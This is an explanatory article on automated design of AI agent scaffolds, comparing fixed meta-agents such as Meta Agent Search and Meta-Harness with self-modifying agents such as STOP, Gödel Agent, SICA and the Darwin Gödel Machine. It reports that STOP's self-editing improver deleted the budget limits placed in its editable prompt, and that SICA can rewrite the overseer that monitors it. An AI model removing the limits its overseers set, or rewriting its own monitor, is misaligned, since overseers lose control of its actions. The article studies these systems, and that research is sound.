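# Automated design of AI agents: fixed meta-agents compared with self-modifying agents

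## Agents, scaffolds and the two ways of automating their design

An AI agent is a language model together with the code that writes its prompts, runs the commands it outputs, stores what happened and determines when to stop. Engineers have mostly written that code by hand. Researchers now also use AI systems to write it, in two ways. In the first, a designer program stays the same for the whole search while the agents it produces change. In the second, an agent edits its own code, and the edited version then makes the next edit. Researchers have begun to test, mostly on software tasks, whether the second method yields better agents and what risks it brings.

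An agent consists of a foundation model, which is a trained language model, and a scaffold, which is everything around that model. In nearly all of this work, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of the scaffold as prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and notes that others often call it a harness. Changing a scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo than retraining a model.

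Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) acknowledge in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* that "agent" has no settled definition. They use the word for systems that contain foundation models as modules and solve tasks by planning, using tools and working through many steps. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define an agent more broadly, as any computable program, with or without a model. In practice, both groups work with agents made of a frozen model and editable Python code.

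The scaffold's effect on an agent is easiest to see in a single tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a self-modifying coding agent, the DGM, that started with two tools: a command shell and a file editor. The editor could change an existing file only by overwriting all of it with text that the model supplied. To correct one line in an 800-line file, the model therefore had to write out the whole file and reproduce the other 799 lines exactly. It could drop a comment or misplace a bracket in any of them, and its operator paid for every line it wrote.

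Suppose the weights stay the same but the editing tool changes. The model now supplies only the faulty string and its replacement, and a few lines of ordinary code make the substitution. The model's output shrinks from 800 lines to about two, though the model has learned nothing. The DGM made this change to its own editor during a run. The old scaffold already allowed precise work, since the shell could handle parts of files, and its description even suggested a command for printing lines 10 to 25. A better tool often just makes an awkward method the obvious one to use. Repeated edits of this general kind, with the weights frozen throughout, raised the score of the DGM's agent from 20.0% to 50.0% on a benchmark of software repairs.

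### The parts of a design loop

A task agent does the work that is scored, such as fixing a bug. A meta-agent writes or edits the scaffolds of agents. In a self-modifying system, one program fills both roles.

Hu and colleagues break automated design into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The search space determines which agents the search can find. PromptBreeder, an earlier system, rewrites only an agent's text prompts, so it can't find an agent with a different workflow. Hu and colleagues therefore let the meta-agent write agents in Python, which can express any computation. Code is also practical because people can read it and foundation models already write it well.

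Comparing a fixed meta-agent with a self-modifying agent takes a slightly finer division, because the two approaches can agree on almost every part.

| Part | What it does | In the DGM's run on software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Produces the text and decisions inside an agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), frozen |
| Task agent | Does the scored work | A Python repository holding prompts, tools and workflow |
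| Meta-agent | Edits the scaffold | The parent, working on its own repository |
| Source of instructions | Proposes what to change | o1, a separate OpenAI model |
| Choice of parent | Picks the stored agent to start from | A weighted lottery that favours high scores and few working children |
| Scoring | Measures the new version, the child | Between 10 and 200 benchmark tasks |

In the DGM, the o1 model decides what the agent should change in its own code. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed and the test results. It must propose one improvement, general enough to help on any repository, and write it as a GitHub issue, the kind of request that programmers file when they want a bug fixed or a feature added. The parent then implements the request in its own code, much as it would handle a benchmark task. The agent cannot edit the component that decides what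 to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues call this a bottleneck. The DGM paper says that nothing fundamental prevents an agent from doing its own diagnosis, and that o1 simply reasoned better than the other models available at the time.

The remaining code is the outer loop, which picks the parent, calls the scoring and stores the child in an archive of earlier agents. In the DGM, the agent can't change this loop either. Systems are therefore self-modifying to different degrees, depending on which of the six parts the agent can change.

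### One line of pseudocode

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM against a version of itself with a fixed meta-agent, a baseline meant to reproduce the approach of Hu and colleagues in the same setting. They print the pseudocode for both. The two listings match except for the line that creates a child:

```
parent modifies itself:           c ← p.modify(p)
original agent modifies parent:   c ← g0.modify(p)
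```

Here p is the parent, c is the child and g0 is the agent the run began with. The name before the dot is the editor, and the name in brackets is the code it works on.

In this example, both lines run for three generations, and each child becomes the next parent. The first edit adds the string-replacement tool. The second adds a check that makes the agent try again whenever its patch changes no real source file. (The DGM discovered a similar check.) The third edit can be anything.

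| Generation | Parent modifies itself | Original agent modifies parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g0 edits g0, overwriting whole files | g0 edits g0, overwriting whole files |
| 2 | g1 edits g1, replacing single strings | g0 edits g1, overwriting whole files |
| 3 | g2 edits g2, replacing strings and checking its patch | g0 edits g2, overwriting whole files |

The first generation is produced the same way in both columns, but the second is not. In the right column, the string-replacement tool exists only as text in the repository that g0 is editing, and g0 still edits with its original tools. The task agents in the right column can still get better, because improvements accumulate in the code. The third child has all three edits and may solve far more tasks than g0, but g0 will also make the fourth edit. The left column computes gₙ₊₁ = gₙ.modify(gₙ), and the right column computes gₙ₊₁ = g0.modify(gₙ).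 An improvement in editing skill helps with later edits only if the agent before the dot has it, and in the right column that agent is always g0.

A bad edit can also make a self-modifying agent worse at editing, or unable to edit at all, which is why the DGM archives only children that can still edit. A fixed meta-agent doesn't face this risk, because nothing it produces can alter it.

An agent that can change its own editor will not necessarily improve it. The DGM paper states that the method relies on an assumption that agents with higher scores on coding tasks will also be better at modifying their own code. This is plausible when the scored work is itself coding, but it fails for other work. In the example from *Hyperagents*, an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own program. An alternative is to have a second meta-agent, rather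 than the agent itself, improve the meta-agent, but the second would then be fixed and have the same limitation.

Scores can rise with either a fixed meta-agent or a self-modifying agent, so a rise is little evidence that the agent making the edits has improved at editing. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement. Showing that the editor has improved requires other evidence, such as a comparison of the two methods with everything else held equal.

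### From proof to testing

The idea of machines that design better machines is much older than language models. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He reasoned that such a machine could design its own successors. Ren and colleagues, who quote the line, point out that Good offered no algorithm. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules, but it relied on its user to judge the results and remove the bad ones.

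The most exacting answer to the problem of judgment came from Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts, one that deals with the world and one that searches for proofs. The program holds axioms about its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the reward that the machine can expect from the present moment t to the end of its life T:

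$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The proof searcher goes through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves that switching to a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code unchanged. The machine then runs that rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

A machine that leaves its code unchanged keeps searching, so the value of waiting includes every better rewrite it might find later. If the machine proves that switching now beats waiting, it has also proved that no later rewrite is worth waiting for. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The regress of meta-agents also disappears, because the proof must cover a rewrite's effect on all later rewrites.

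The drawback is that the machine must skip every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even unlimited computing power would not remove this restriction. A real machine also has to find its proofs within limited time and memory. Schmidhuber played this down, arguing that where no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. That seems too quick, because engineers often adopt changes without proof after testing them.

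Testing is almost the only way to find out whether a change improves an agent built on a language model. Zhang and colleagues consider whether a coding agent would benefit from an extra tool for running tests. The effect of even this seemingly obvious improvement depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a tool tuned to one setup may confuse the agent in another. Proving the gain in advance would require axioms that predict how a particular network responds to a new line in its prompt, and nobody has those. The DGM keeps the self-rewriting of the Gödel machine but replaces the proof with a benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues compare this to evolution, where mutations are not vetted in advance.

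Schmidhuber's self-modifying learners of the 1990s already relied on testing. Their "success-story algorithm" periodically undid any self-modification that had not led to faster reward. He rightly regarded the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, but today's systems more closely resemble the earlier learners. Testing changes instead of proving them useful gives up the guarantee of optimality. A search that follows scores can get stuck at a version that no small edit improves, which is one reason the DGM keeps an archive of earlier agents. Scores also measure performance only on the tasks used in the test.

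### How the two benchmarks score an agent

Most of the experiments test agents on SWE-bench Verified, Polyglot, or samples of them. In both benchmarks, the agent receives a code repository and a written instruction and edits the files. Tests then check its work, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, which human reviewers screened to remove unsolvable ones. Each task is a real issue from a public Python project on GitHub, and solving it may require changes to several files. The tests used to grade a solution are hidden from the agent, so it has to write its own to check a fix. The benchmark is so widely used that its tasks are probably in the training data of foundation models.

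Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding tool Aider, created Polyglot and uses it mainly to evaluate Aider. Its exercises cover C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and most ask for a solution written from scratch in a single file. It is less well known than SWE-bench, so it is less likely to have leaked into training data. The public leaderboard allows two attempts and shows the agent test feedback after the first. Zhang and colleagues allow one attempt and no feedback, which is harder, so their Polyglot figures cannot be compared directly with the leaderboard's.

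Running every new agent on a full benchmark would cost too much, so the DGM tests agents in stages. The DGM paper estimates that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 60 Polyglot tasks about $5 with OpenAI's smaller o3-mini. On SWE-bench, a new agent first attempts 10 tasks, to show that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive, it attempts another 140. On Polyglot, it attempts 10 tasks, and gets the larger set of 50 only if it solves more than 40% of those 10.

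Samples this small give noisy scores. If the tasks were independent draws, the score of an agent with a true success rate of 40% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points on 60 tasks, and the score of one with a true rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points on 200. The SWE-bench sample is also narrow. According to the task lists in the paper's appendix, the first 60 tasks all come from two projects, the web framework Django and the documentation generator Sphinx, and 153 of the 200 are from Django. A gap of a few points between two agents on these sets could easily be due to chance, and a larger one may partly reflect how well each agent handles Django.

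## How a fixed meta-agent searches for new agents

Hu and colleagues demonstrated automated agent design with an algorithm called Meta Agent Search. Its meta-agent is GPT-4o with fixed prompts, and the agents it designs run on the cheaper and weaker GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are useful only for comparing designs.

### The loop in Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues supply a framework of under 100 lines for routine work, such as sending a prompt to a model and reading the reply. The meta-agent writes only one Python function, `forward`, which receives a task and returns an answer. Within that function, the meta-agent is free to choose how often to call the model, what instructions to give it, and what to do with the replies.

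The archive starts with five to seven hand-designed agents. The simplest uses chain-of-thought, which asks the model to reason in writing before it answers. Others combine several sampled answers, have the model criticise and revise its own work, or run a debate between model calls given different expert roles.

1. The outer loop puts the archive into the meta-agent's prompt, with the code and score of every design so far. The prompt also holds the framework, a description of the domain and a list of common coding mistakes. It asks for an "interestingly new" agent that will score well.
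2. The meta-agent replies with its reasoning, a name for the design and the code of `forward`.
3. The meta-agent reviews its proposal twice. It first compares the design with the archive, looks for bugs and may switch to a different idea. It then checks the code against the list of mistakes.
4. The outer loop runs the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta-agent receives the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
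5. The outer loop stores the agent and its score in the archive.

The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones, and no rule determines which one a new agent must build on, so the meta-agent can borrow from any of them. It is given each agent's score but has no log of the questions the agent got wrong or the steps that led to those errors. Hu and colleagues list analyzing such logs as future work.

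### One discovered agent

The first test domain was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues used 20 puzzles for the search and 60 for testing, all of them easy, with grids of at most 5 by 5 cells. Agents had to answer by writing a program that carries out the rule.

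After 25 iterations, the best agent was one the meta-agent named the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". It first calls GPT-3.5 five times, and each call writes a candidate program. A tool runs each candidate on the puzzle's example grids, and the agent drops any that solves none of them. For each remaining candidate, one call writes feedback of the kind a human reviewer might give, and three more calls, labelled as experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity, add their reviews. The agent merges each candidate's feedback and requests a revised program three times. It then ranks the results by the number of example grids they solve, and a last call reads the top three and writes the final program. If all five candidates remain after the first test, one puzzle takes 41 model calls.

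Hu and colleagues traced the parts to the iterations in which they first appeared. A design that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best appeared in iteration 3, varied feedback in iteration 5, expert reviewers in iteration 11 and human-like feedback in iteration 12. These ideas did not score highly at first, which supports keeping weak designs in the archive.

The code that Hu and colleagues print is less sophisticated than this description suggests. To remove repetition from the merged feedback, it splits the text into single words, drops the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the model that revises the program receives a jumble of words. The code also fails to assign the three expert roles. It uses "Efficiency Expert" and the other two titles only as names for the calls and leaves each role at the framework's default, "helpful assistant". Because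 it files each review under the reviewer's role, and all three reviewers share one, the last review overwrites the other two. Neither mistake causes a crash, so the repair step did not detect them, and the self-reviews missed them too. The agent still scored highest, perhaps mainly because it writes five programs and tests them on the examples.

### What the searches gained

The agent solved 13.7% (±3.9 points) of the 60 test puzzles, compared with 8.0% (±3.2 points) for the best human-designed agent. These 95% intervals overlap. Hu and colleagues tested every discovered agent on the same 60 puzzles and reported the three that scored highest. Selecting agents by their test scores inflates the reported results, and there were far fewer human-designed agents to select from.

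The other four domains were question-answering benchmarks: DROP for reading comprehension, MGSM for school mathematics in several languages, MMLU for general knowledge and GPQA for graduate-level science. Each search ran for 30 iterations. The table also includes results for a method that optimises only the prompt and for a run of Meta Agent Search that began with an empty archive. DROP scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

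| Domain | Best design by people | Prompt optimisation | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains in reading and mathematics are large, but those in general knowledge and science are about as big as the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better workflow can catch slips in reading or arithmetic but cannot supply facts that the model never learned. Surprisingly, the search did much better in mathematics when it started without human designs. The researchers guess that the empty archive led the meta-agent to try a wider range of ideas.

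Some of the gains carried over to new tasks. The best agents from the MGSM search scored 69.5% on GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, compared with 43.6% for the best human-designed agent. On reading comprehension, they scored 71.9, compared with 65.8 for the best human-designed agent. None of them beat the best human-designed agent on science.

Hu and colleagues also tested the three best ARC agents with stronger models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of them solved 48.3% of the puzzles, compared with 39.3% for the best human-designed agent. The Structured Feedback agent solved only 38.7%. Hu and colleagues infer that GPT-3.5 judges answers poorly and so needs elaborate feedback, while better models do well with simpler feedback. This explanation is hard to believe because the elaborate feedback reached GPT-3.5 as disconnected words.

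None of these experiments involved repository-level software work, in which an agent explores a codebase, edits existing files and runs the project's tests. Hu and colleagues list coding among their domains, but they mean the ARC puzzles, and they state that they evaluated only single-step question answering. Results for this method on software benchmarks in later papers come from other researchers' re-creations of it, such as the version with a fixed meta-agent that Zhang and colleagues built inside the DGM.

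### Whether earlier designs help the meta-agent

Meta Agent Search rests on the idea that the meta-agent learns from its archive. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested that idea by changing only what the meta-agent sees. They kept the same pair of models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and the same four question-answering benchmarks, and compared three rules:

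- **Cumulative:** the prompt contains every earlier design, as in the original method.
- **Parallel:** the prompt contains only the seven starting designs, so each new agent is a fresh attempt.
- **Evolutionary:** the prompt contains the seven highest-scoring designs found so far.

El and colleagues ran each search for 30 iterations and repeated it three times. They chose the agent with the highest score on the training questions, then tested it on questions the search had not used.

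| Benchmark | Best starting design | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta-agent did worse on all four benchmarks when it was shown all its earlier attempts than when it was shown none. Most of the average difference comes from mathematics, and there were only three runs. El and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary rule works best. It has the best training scores, but on unseen questions it is level with the parallel rule, under which the meta-agent learns nothing from earlier attempts. For this pair of models, much of the apparent gain from building on earlier agents may come from making 30 attempts and keeping the best.

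El and colleagues also asked whether the 30 agents differ enough to be useful together, for instance by sending each question to the agent most likely to answer it correctly. They compared the agents by their scores on each training question. The agents mostly succeeded on the same questions, and those from the evolutionary rule were more alike than those from the parallel rule. Agents from the cumulative rule looked the most varied, but the similarity measure makes weak agents look different from all others, and that rule produced more weak agents. For about 95% of the training questions, at least one of the 90 agents pooled from three runs answered correctly, though with that many agents, many multiple-choice questions will be answered correctly by luck.

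The last part of the study concerns money. A search has a fixed cost, and the resulting agent then costs something for every question it answers. Write C₀ for the cost of the search, c for an agent's cost per question and a for its accuracy, with the subscripts d for the designed agent and h for the best starting design. After n questions, the designed agent is cheaper per correct answer when

$$\frac{C_0 + n\,c_d}{n\,a_d} < \frac{c_h}{a_h}$$

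As n grows, the share of C₀ in each answer shrinks towards zero, and the left side approaches c_d/a_d. If that ratio is already higher than c_h/a_h, the search never pays for itself. Suppose the starting design costs 1 cent per question and gets half of them right, so that a correct answer costs 2 cents. A designed agent that gets 60% right at 1.5 cents per question costs more, at 2.5 cents per correct answer. At 1.1 cents per question, it would cost about 1.8 cents per correct answer, and a $300 search would pay for itself after 300,000 questions.

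In the experiments, the designed agents cost more to run on average than the starting designs because they make more model calls. El and colleagues found that the search paid for itself in only two cases, DROP and MMLU with the parallel rule, after about 15,000 questions each. The cumulative rule was also the most expensive way to search, because its prompt grows with each iteration. This accounting treats a correct answer as worth the same from either agent and ignores the consequences of a wrong one. Someone who needs 70% accuracy and has an agent stuck at 60% might be willing to pay more per answer.

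### Meta-Harness: a designer that reads the logs

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a fixed designer the logs that Meta Agent Search left out. The designer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.6. After each test, the outer loop saves the candidate's source code, scores and full execution traces in a folder. The traces record every prompt, tool call and output. These folders soon hold far more text than a model can read at once, so the designer searches them with terminal commands and chooses which files to open. In a run on coding tasks, it opened a median of 82 files per iteration, of which about 41% were source code from earlier candidates and 40% were traces.

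The designer can rewrite the whole scaffold, which in these experiments is a single Python file that controls prompts, retrieval, memory and the order of steps. It can start from any earlier version. The scoring runs outside the designer, and a short instruction document lists the files that are off limits. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 iterations and takes a few hours.

Lee and colleagues measured the value of the traces on text classification, using the questions from the search itself:

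| What the designer could read | Median candidate (%) | Best candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Independent attempts with no history had a median of 34.0% and a best of 44.2%. A designer that saw only code and scores therefore did no better than one that started afresh each time. El and colleagues found the same with much older models. History became useful when the traces were added. Summaries of the traces did not help, presumably because they left out the details that explain a failure.

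The final gains were mixed. On three text-classification datasets, the chosen scaffold averaged 48.6% on the test sets, against 40.9% for the best human-designed scaffold, and used less than a quarter as much context. Most of the accuracy gain came from LawBench, a task of predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. Accuracy fell by two points on predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions. On olympiad mathematics, a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, but a standard keyword search alone raised it by 3.4 points.

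The coding test used TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out on the command line. In one logged run, the designer started from a strong human-written scaffold that scored 64.4%. Its first two versions fixed plausible bugs and scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The designer noticed that both also contained a new prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself, and concluded that the agent was deleting files it still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept the bug fixes and got 63.3%. Three more changes to the agent's control flow and prompts also failed.

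In the seventh iteration, the designer kept the existing agent unchanged except for adding one shell command that runs before the first model call. The command lists the working directory, the installed languages and package managers, and the available memory, which the agent had usually spent its first two to four turns finding out. The addition takes about 80 lines, and the resulting agent was the best version of the run.

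The resulting scaffold solved 76.4% of the tasks with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for the scaffold it was developed from, a difference of about one and a half tasks out of 89. With the smaller Haiku 4.5 it solved 37.6%, about two points above the best previous agent. Lee and colleagues ran both the search and the final test on the same 89 tasks. They defend this as common practice on a small, expensive benchmark, and they checked the scaffold for text copied from particular tasks. That check can't rule out that the scaffold merely suits these 89 tasks, and such small margins are weak evidence of a general improvement. *HERO* (2026), a paper on program generation, also ran Meta-Harness, with GPT-5 as the designer, but didn't give the designer access to the evaluation examples.

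*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) independently tested what such a search improves. It ran Meta-Harness with the newer Claude Opus 5 as the designer and let the finished agents attempt each task up to 128 times. On LawBench, the original scaffold solved 53 of 100 cases at least once in 64 attempts. The new one solved 56, made up of 49 of the original 53 and 7 others. The success rate on a single attempt rose by 25 percentage points, 21 of which came from the 49 cases that both could solve. The search had mostly made the model more reliable on cases it could already solve occasionally, which helps users who get only one attempt.

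A scaffold can do more when it controls what information the model obtains. In one example from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require two linked searches, the original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the needed article in 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times. On the hardest HotpotQA questions, however, new scaffolds only slightly increased the share that the model could solve within 128 attempts. After Kim and colleagues repeated the scaffold search with more weight on hard questions, the 8-billion-parameter model solved only 73% of them, compared with 78% for a 32-billion-parameter model with the original scaffold.

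### Advantages of a fixed designer, and its limit

A reviewer can inspect a fixed meta-agent before a run, and the inspection will still be valid at the end. The prompts of Meta Agent Search, for example, fill a few pages, and only the archive included in them changes between iterations. The inspection covers only the meta-agent's code and prompts, because nobody can read the weights of the underlying model in the same way. The agents that the meta-agent produces also need separate checks.

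The code of those agents is at least readable. Lee and colleagues point out that a scaffold fitted too closely to its test questions often shows it in the code, for example in a long chain of special cases. Kim and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in their text-classification scaffold, which chose its prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. When there were many short labels, it used a prompt that allowed several answers, which suits criminal cases with more than one charge. On a dataset of bank customers' questions, where exactly one label is correct, the same rule produced double answers and lowered accuracy. A reader can find this flaw before the agent goes into use. But the scaffolds from Meta-Harness run from 100 to 1,000 lines, and the errors in the ARC agent show that flaws can go unnoticed unless someone reads the code closely.

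The search is also a one-time expense. Hu and colleagues paid about $500 for a run on ARC and $300 for one in each of the other domains, mainly to test candidates. Once the search ends, the chosen agent works without the meta-agent, and its owner can copy it or move it to another model. According to calculations by El and colleagues, whether the search is worth the expense depends on how much the agent is used and what it costs to run.

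The task agent does not need to be able to program. GPT-4o wrote the code, and GPT-3.5 only had to answer questions. In Meta-Harness, a large commercial model designed scaffolds for small open ones. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), by contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model edits its own scaffold without an outside designer, but the researchers also trained the model's weights.

The drawback is that the meta-agent, like g0 in the earlier example, does not improve during the run. Hu and colleagues wrote the list of common coding mistakes in its prompt themselves, and found that the list improved the code. If GPT-4o starts making a new kind of mistake halfway through a run, the list stays the same.

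Meta-Harness eases this limit because its designer has more to read with every iteration and can learn from past failures, but the designer's tools and instructions stay the same. Lee and colleagues report that rewriting the instruction document affected the quality of a search more than changing the number of iterations did, and they recommend several short trial runs to refine it. People therefore improve the designer between runs, and they can also replace its model with a stronger one. The designer's skill matters a good deal. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which tested current coding agents as designers, reports that weak runs often settled on a minimal agent early and stopped improving it. Hu and colleagues noted that a meta-agent is itself an agent, so the same kind of search could improve it, but they left that to future work.

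## How an agent edits its own code

Unlike a fixed designer, a self-modifying agent can improve its own editing during a run if it can change the code it edits with. The first such systems differed mainly in how much of that code the agent could change.

### What the first systems could change

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, opened a single short program to change. This program, the improver, takes a piece of code s, a function u that scores such code, and a language model L. The researchers' first version asks the model for several better versions of s and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can also work on itself. After t rounds, the improver is

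$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Here û measures how good an improver is. It runs the improver on a set D of tasks and averages the scores of the programs that come back:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

The model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed.

The main task was to label strings of ten bits. Each label shows whether a secret subset of the string's bits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the labels given as examples are wrong. A program must infer the rule from these examples and label new strings. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score rose as the improver rewrote itself. With GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, it fell, so self-editing can make results worse when the model writes poor code.

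Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the stronger GPT-4 improvers on five other tasks. It beat the original improver on all of them, though by very different margins. On 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that satisfy a logical formula, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a version of the quadratic assignment problem, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the improver's budget limits into its prompt. The prompt was part of the code the model could edit, and in later rounds the model deleted the limits. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver cannot change.

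In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an agent access to nearly all of its own program while it was running. They used monkey patching, which replaces a function in memory without restarting the program. The agent can read its code, test itself on validation questions, rewrite its functions and call its improvement routine again.

Write π for the code that answers questions, I for the code that makes improvements, r for the score and g for the goal. With a fixed meta-agent, I never changes. The Gödel Agent computes

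$$\pi_{t+1},\, I_{t+1} = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g)$$

so each step can also replace the code that will make the next improvement. While working on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, the agent added more detailed error traces to its own improvement code.

The agent was scored on answering questions. On the four benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used, it scored 64.2% in mathematics, compared with 53.4% for Meta Agent Search, and was at most 1.5 points ahead on the other three. Yin and colleagues took the comparison scores from the earlier paper but left out a run of Meta Agent Search that started with an empty archive and reached 67.5% in mathematics. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a self-editing agent beats a fixed meta-agent.

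The unrestricted Gödel Agent scored 90.6% in mathematics. Yin and colleagues attribute this version's high scores mainly to its calls to more powerful models such as GPT-4o. In one run on the Game of 24, the agent stopped using the language model after six failed attempts, wrote an ordinary search program and solved every puzzle. Both changes were sensible, but neither made the agent better at editing code.

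### SICA: an agent that works on its own repository

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, extended self-editing to real software work. Their agent, SICA, can change its whole Python codebase, including its prompts, its tools and the sub-agents it calls to do parts of a job. It can also rewrite its overseer, a model call that checks about every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task. The overseer can cancel the agent's work.

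After each round of tests, the best version so far becomes the editor. It looks through the archive of earlier versions and their results, chooses an improvement and writes the next version. Robeyns and colleagues define "best" by a formula that counts more than correct answers. With p for the benchmark score, c for the cost in dollars and t for the time in seconds, the value of an agent's work is

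$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

An agent that runs out of time gets half the formula's result. An agent that solves a problem in just under 300 seconds at a cost of $10 gets about 0.5, the same as one that gives a wrong answer instantly and for free. So the formula strongly favours fast, cheap agents.

SICA's score on a fixed random subset of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53% in 14 iterations, then fell to 51% in the fifteenth and last. The agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for a reasoning sub-agent, and the run cost about $7,000.

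Like the DGM, SICA started with an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files. Its first three edits were all meant to make file editing faster or more precise. The fifth added a tool that summarises relevant code, so that the agent could explore a repository with less reading. The ninth added a tool that finds where a function or variable is defined by parsing the code, and the twelfth combined this with a quick text search. Human engineers had already found that such tools matter. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), GPT-4 with a simple file-retrieval system solved about 1.7% of SWE-bench issues, while SWE-agent, which gave the model a purpose-built interface to files and the shell, solved about 12.5%.

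The size of SICA's gain is uncertain. Robeyns and colleagues allowed only five minutes per problem, which they acknowledge may have lowered the starting score, and they attribute much of the early improvement to faster and cheaper editing. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the 53% is the highest of 16 measurements on the same tasks. Still, a 36-point rise is too large to dismiss as noise. The scores are now of historical interest because the best systems had passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025.

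SICA gained little where the model was already strong. In a separate run on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79%, while the starting agent built around it averaged 76%. Later versions improved only slightly. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that added reasoning steps interrupted the reasoning the model had learned in training.

| System | What the agent can edit | What stays fixed | Scored work |
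|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | One improver program | Model, tasks, scoring | Small algorithmic problems |
| Gödel Agent | Its running code, including the code that makes improvements | Model weights, scoring | Mostly question answering |
| SICA | Its whole codebase | Model weights, rule for choosing the next editor | Software repairs and other coding tasks |
| DGM | Its own repository | Model weights, diagnosis step, archive, choice of parent, scoring | Software repairs or programming exercises |

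### One DGM edit from start to finish

In the DGM's run on software repairs, agent 24 was the first in the winning lineage to have the string-replacement tool. An earlier edit had already let its parent view a chosen range of lines, but to change a file, the parent still had to overwrite the whole file or use the shell.

The edit began with o1 diagnosing why the parent agent had failed a task. The fixed prompt included the parent's code, log, failed patch and test results, as well as the hidden tests themselves. o1 had to list several possible improvements and choose one. The parent received only o1's suggestion for implementing that improvement and the resulting feature request.

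In this case, o1 asked for the removal of the `edit` command and a new command called `str_replace`. The new command should take the old text and the new text, and should change the file only if the old text occurs exactly once. (Zhang and colleagues print this request under agent 6 and a different one under agent 24, but the code of the two agents shows that the labels are swapped.)

The parent had to build the new tool with the old ones. The code it wrote follows these steps:

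```
count how often the old text occurs in the file
  not at all:      report an error and change nothing
  more than once:  report an error and change nothing
  exactly once:    insert the new text in its place and save
```

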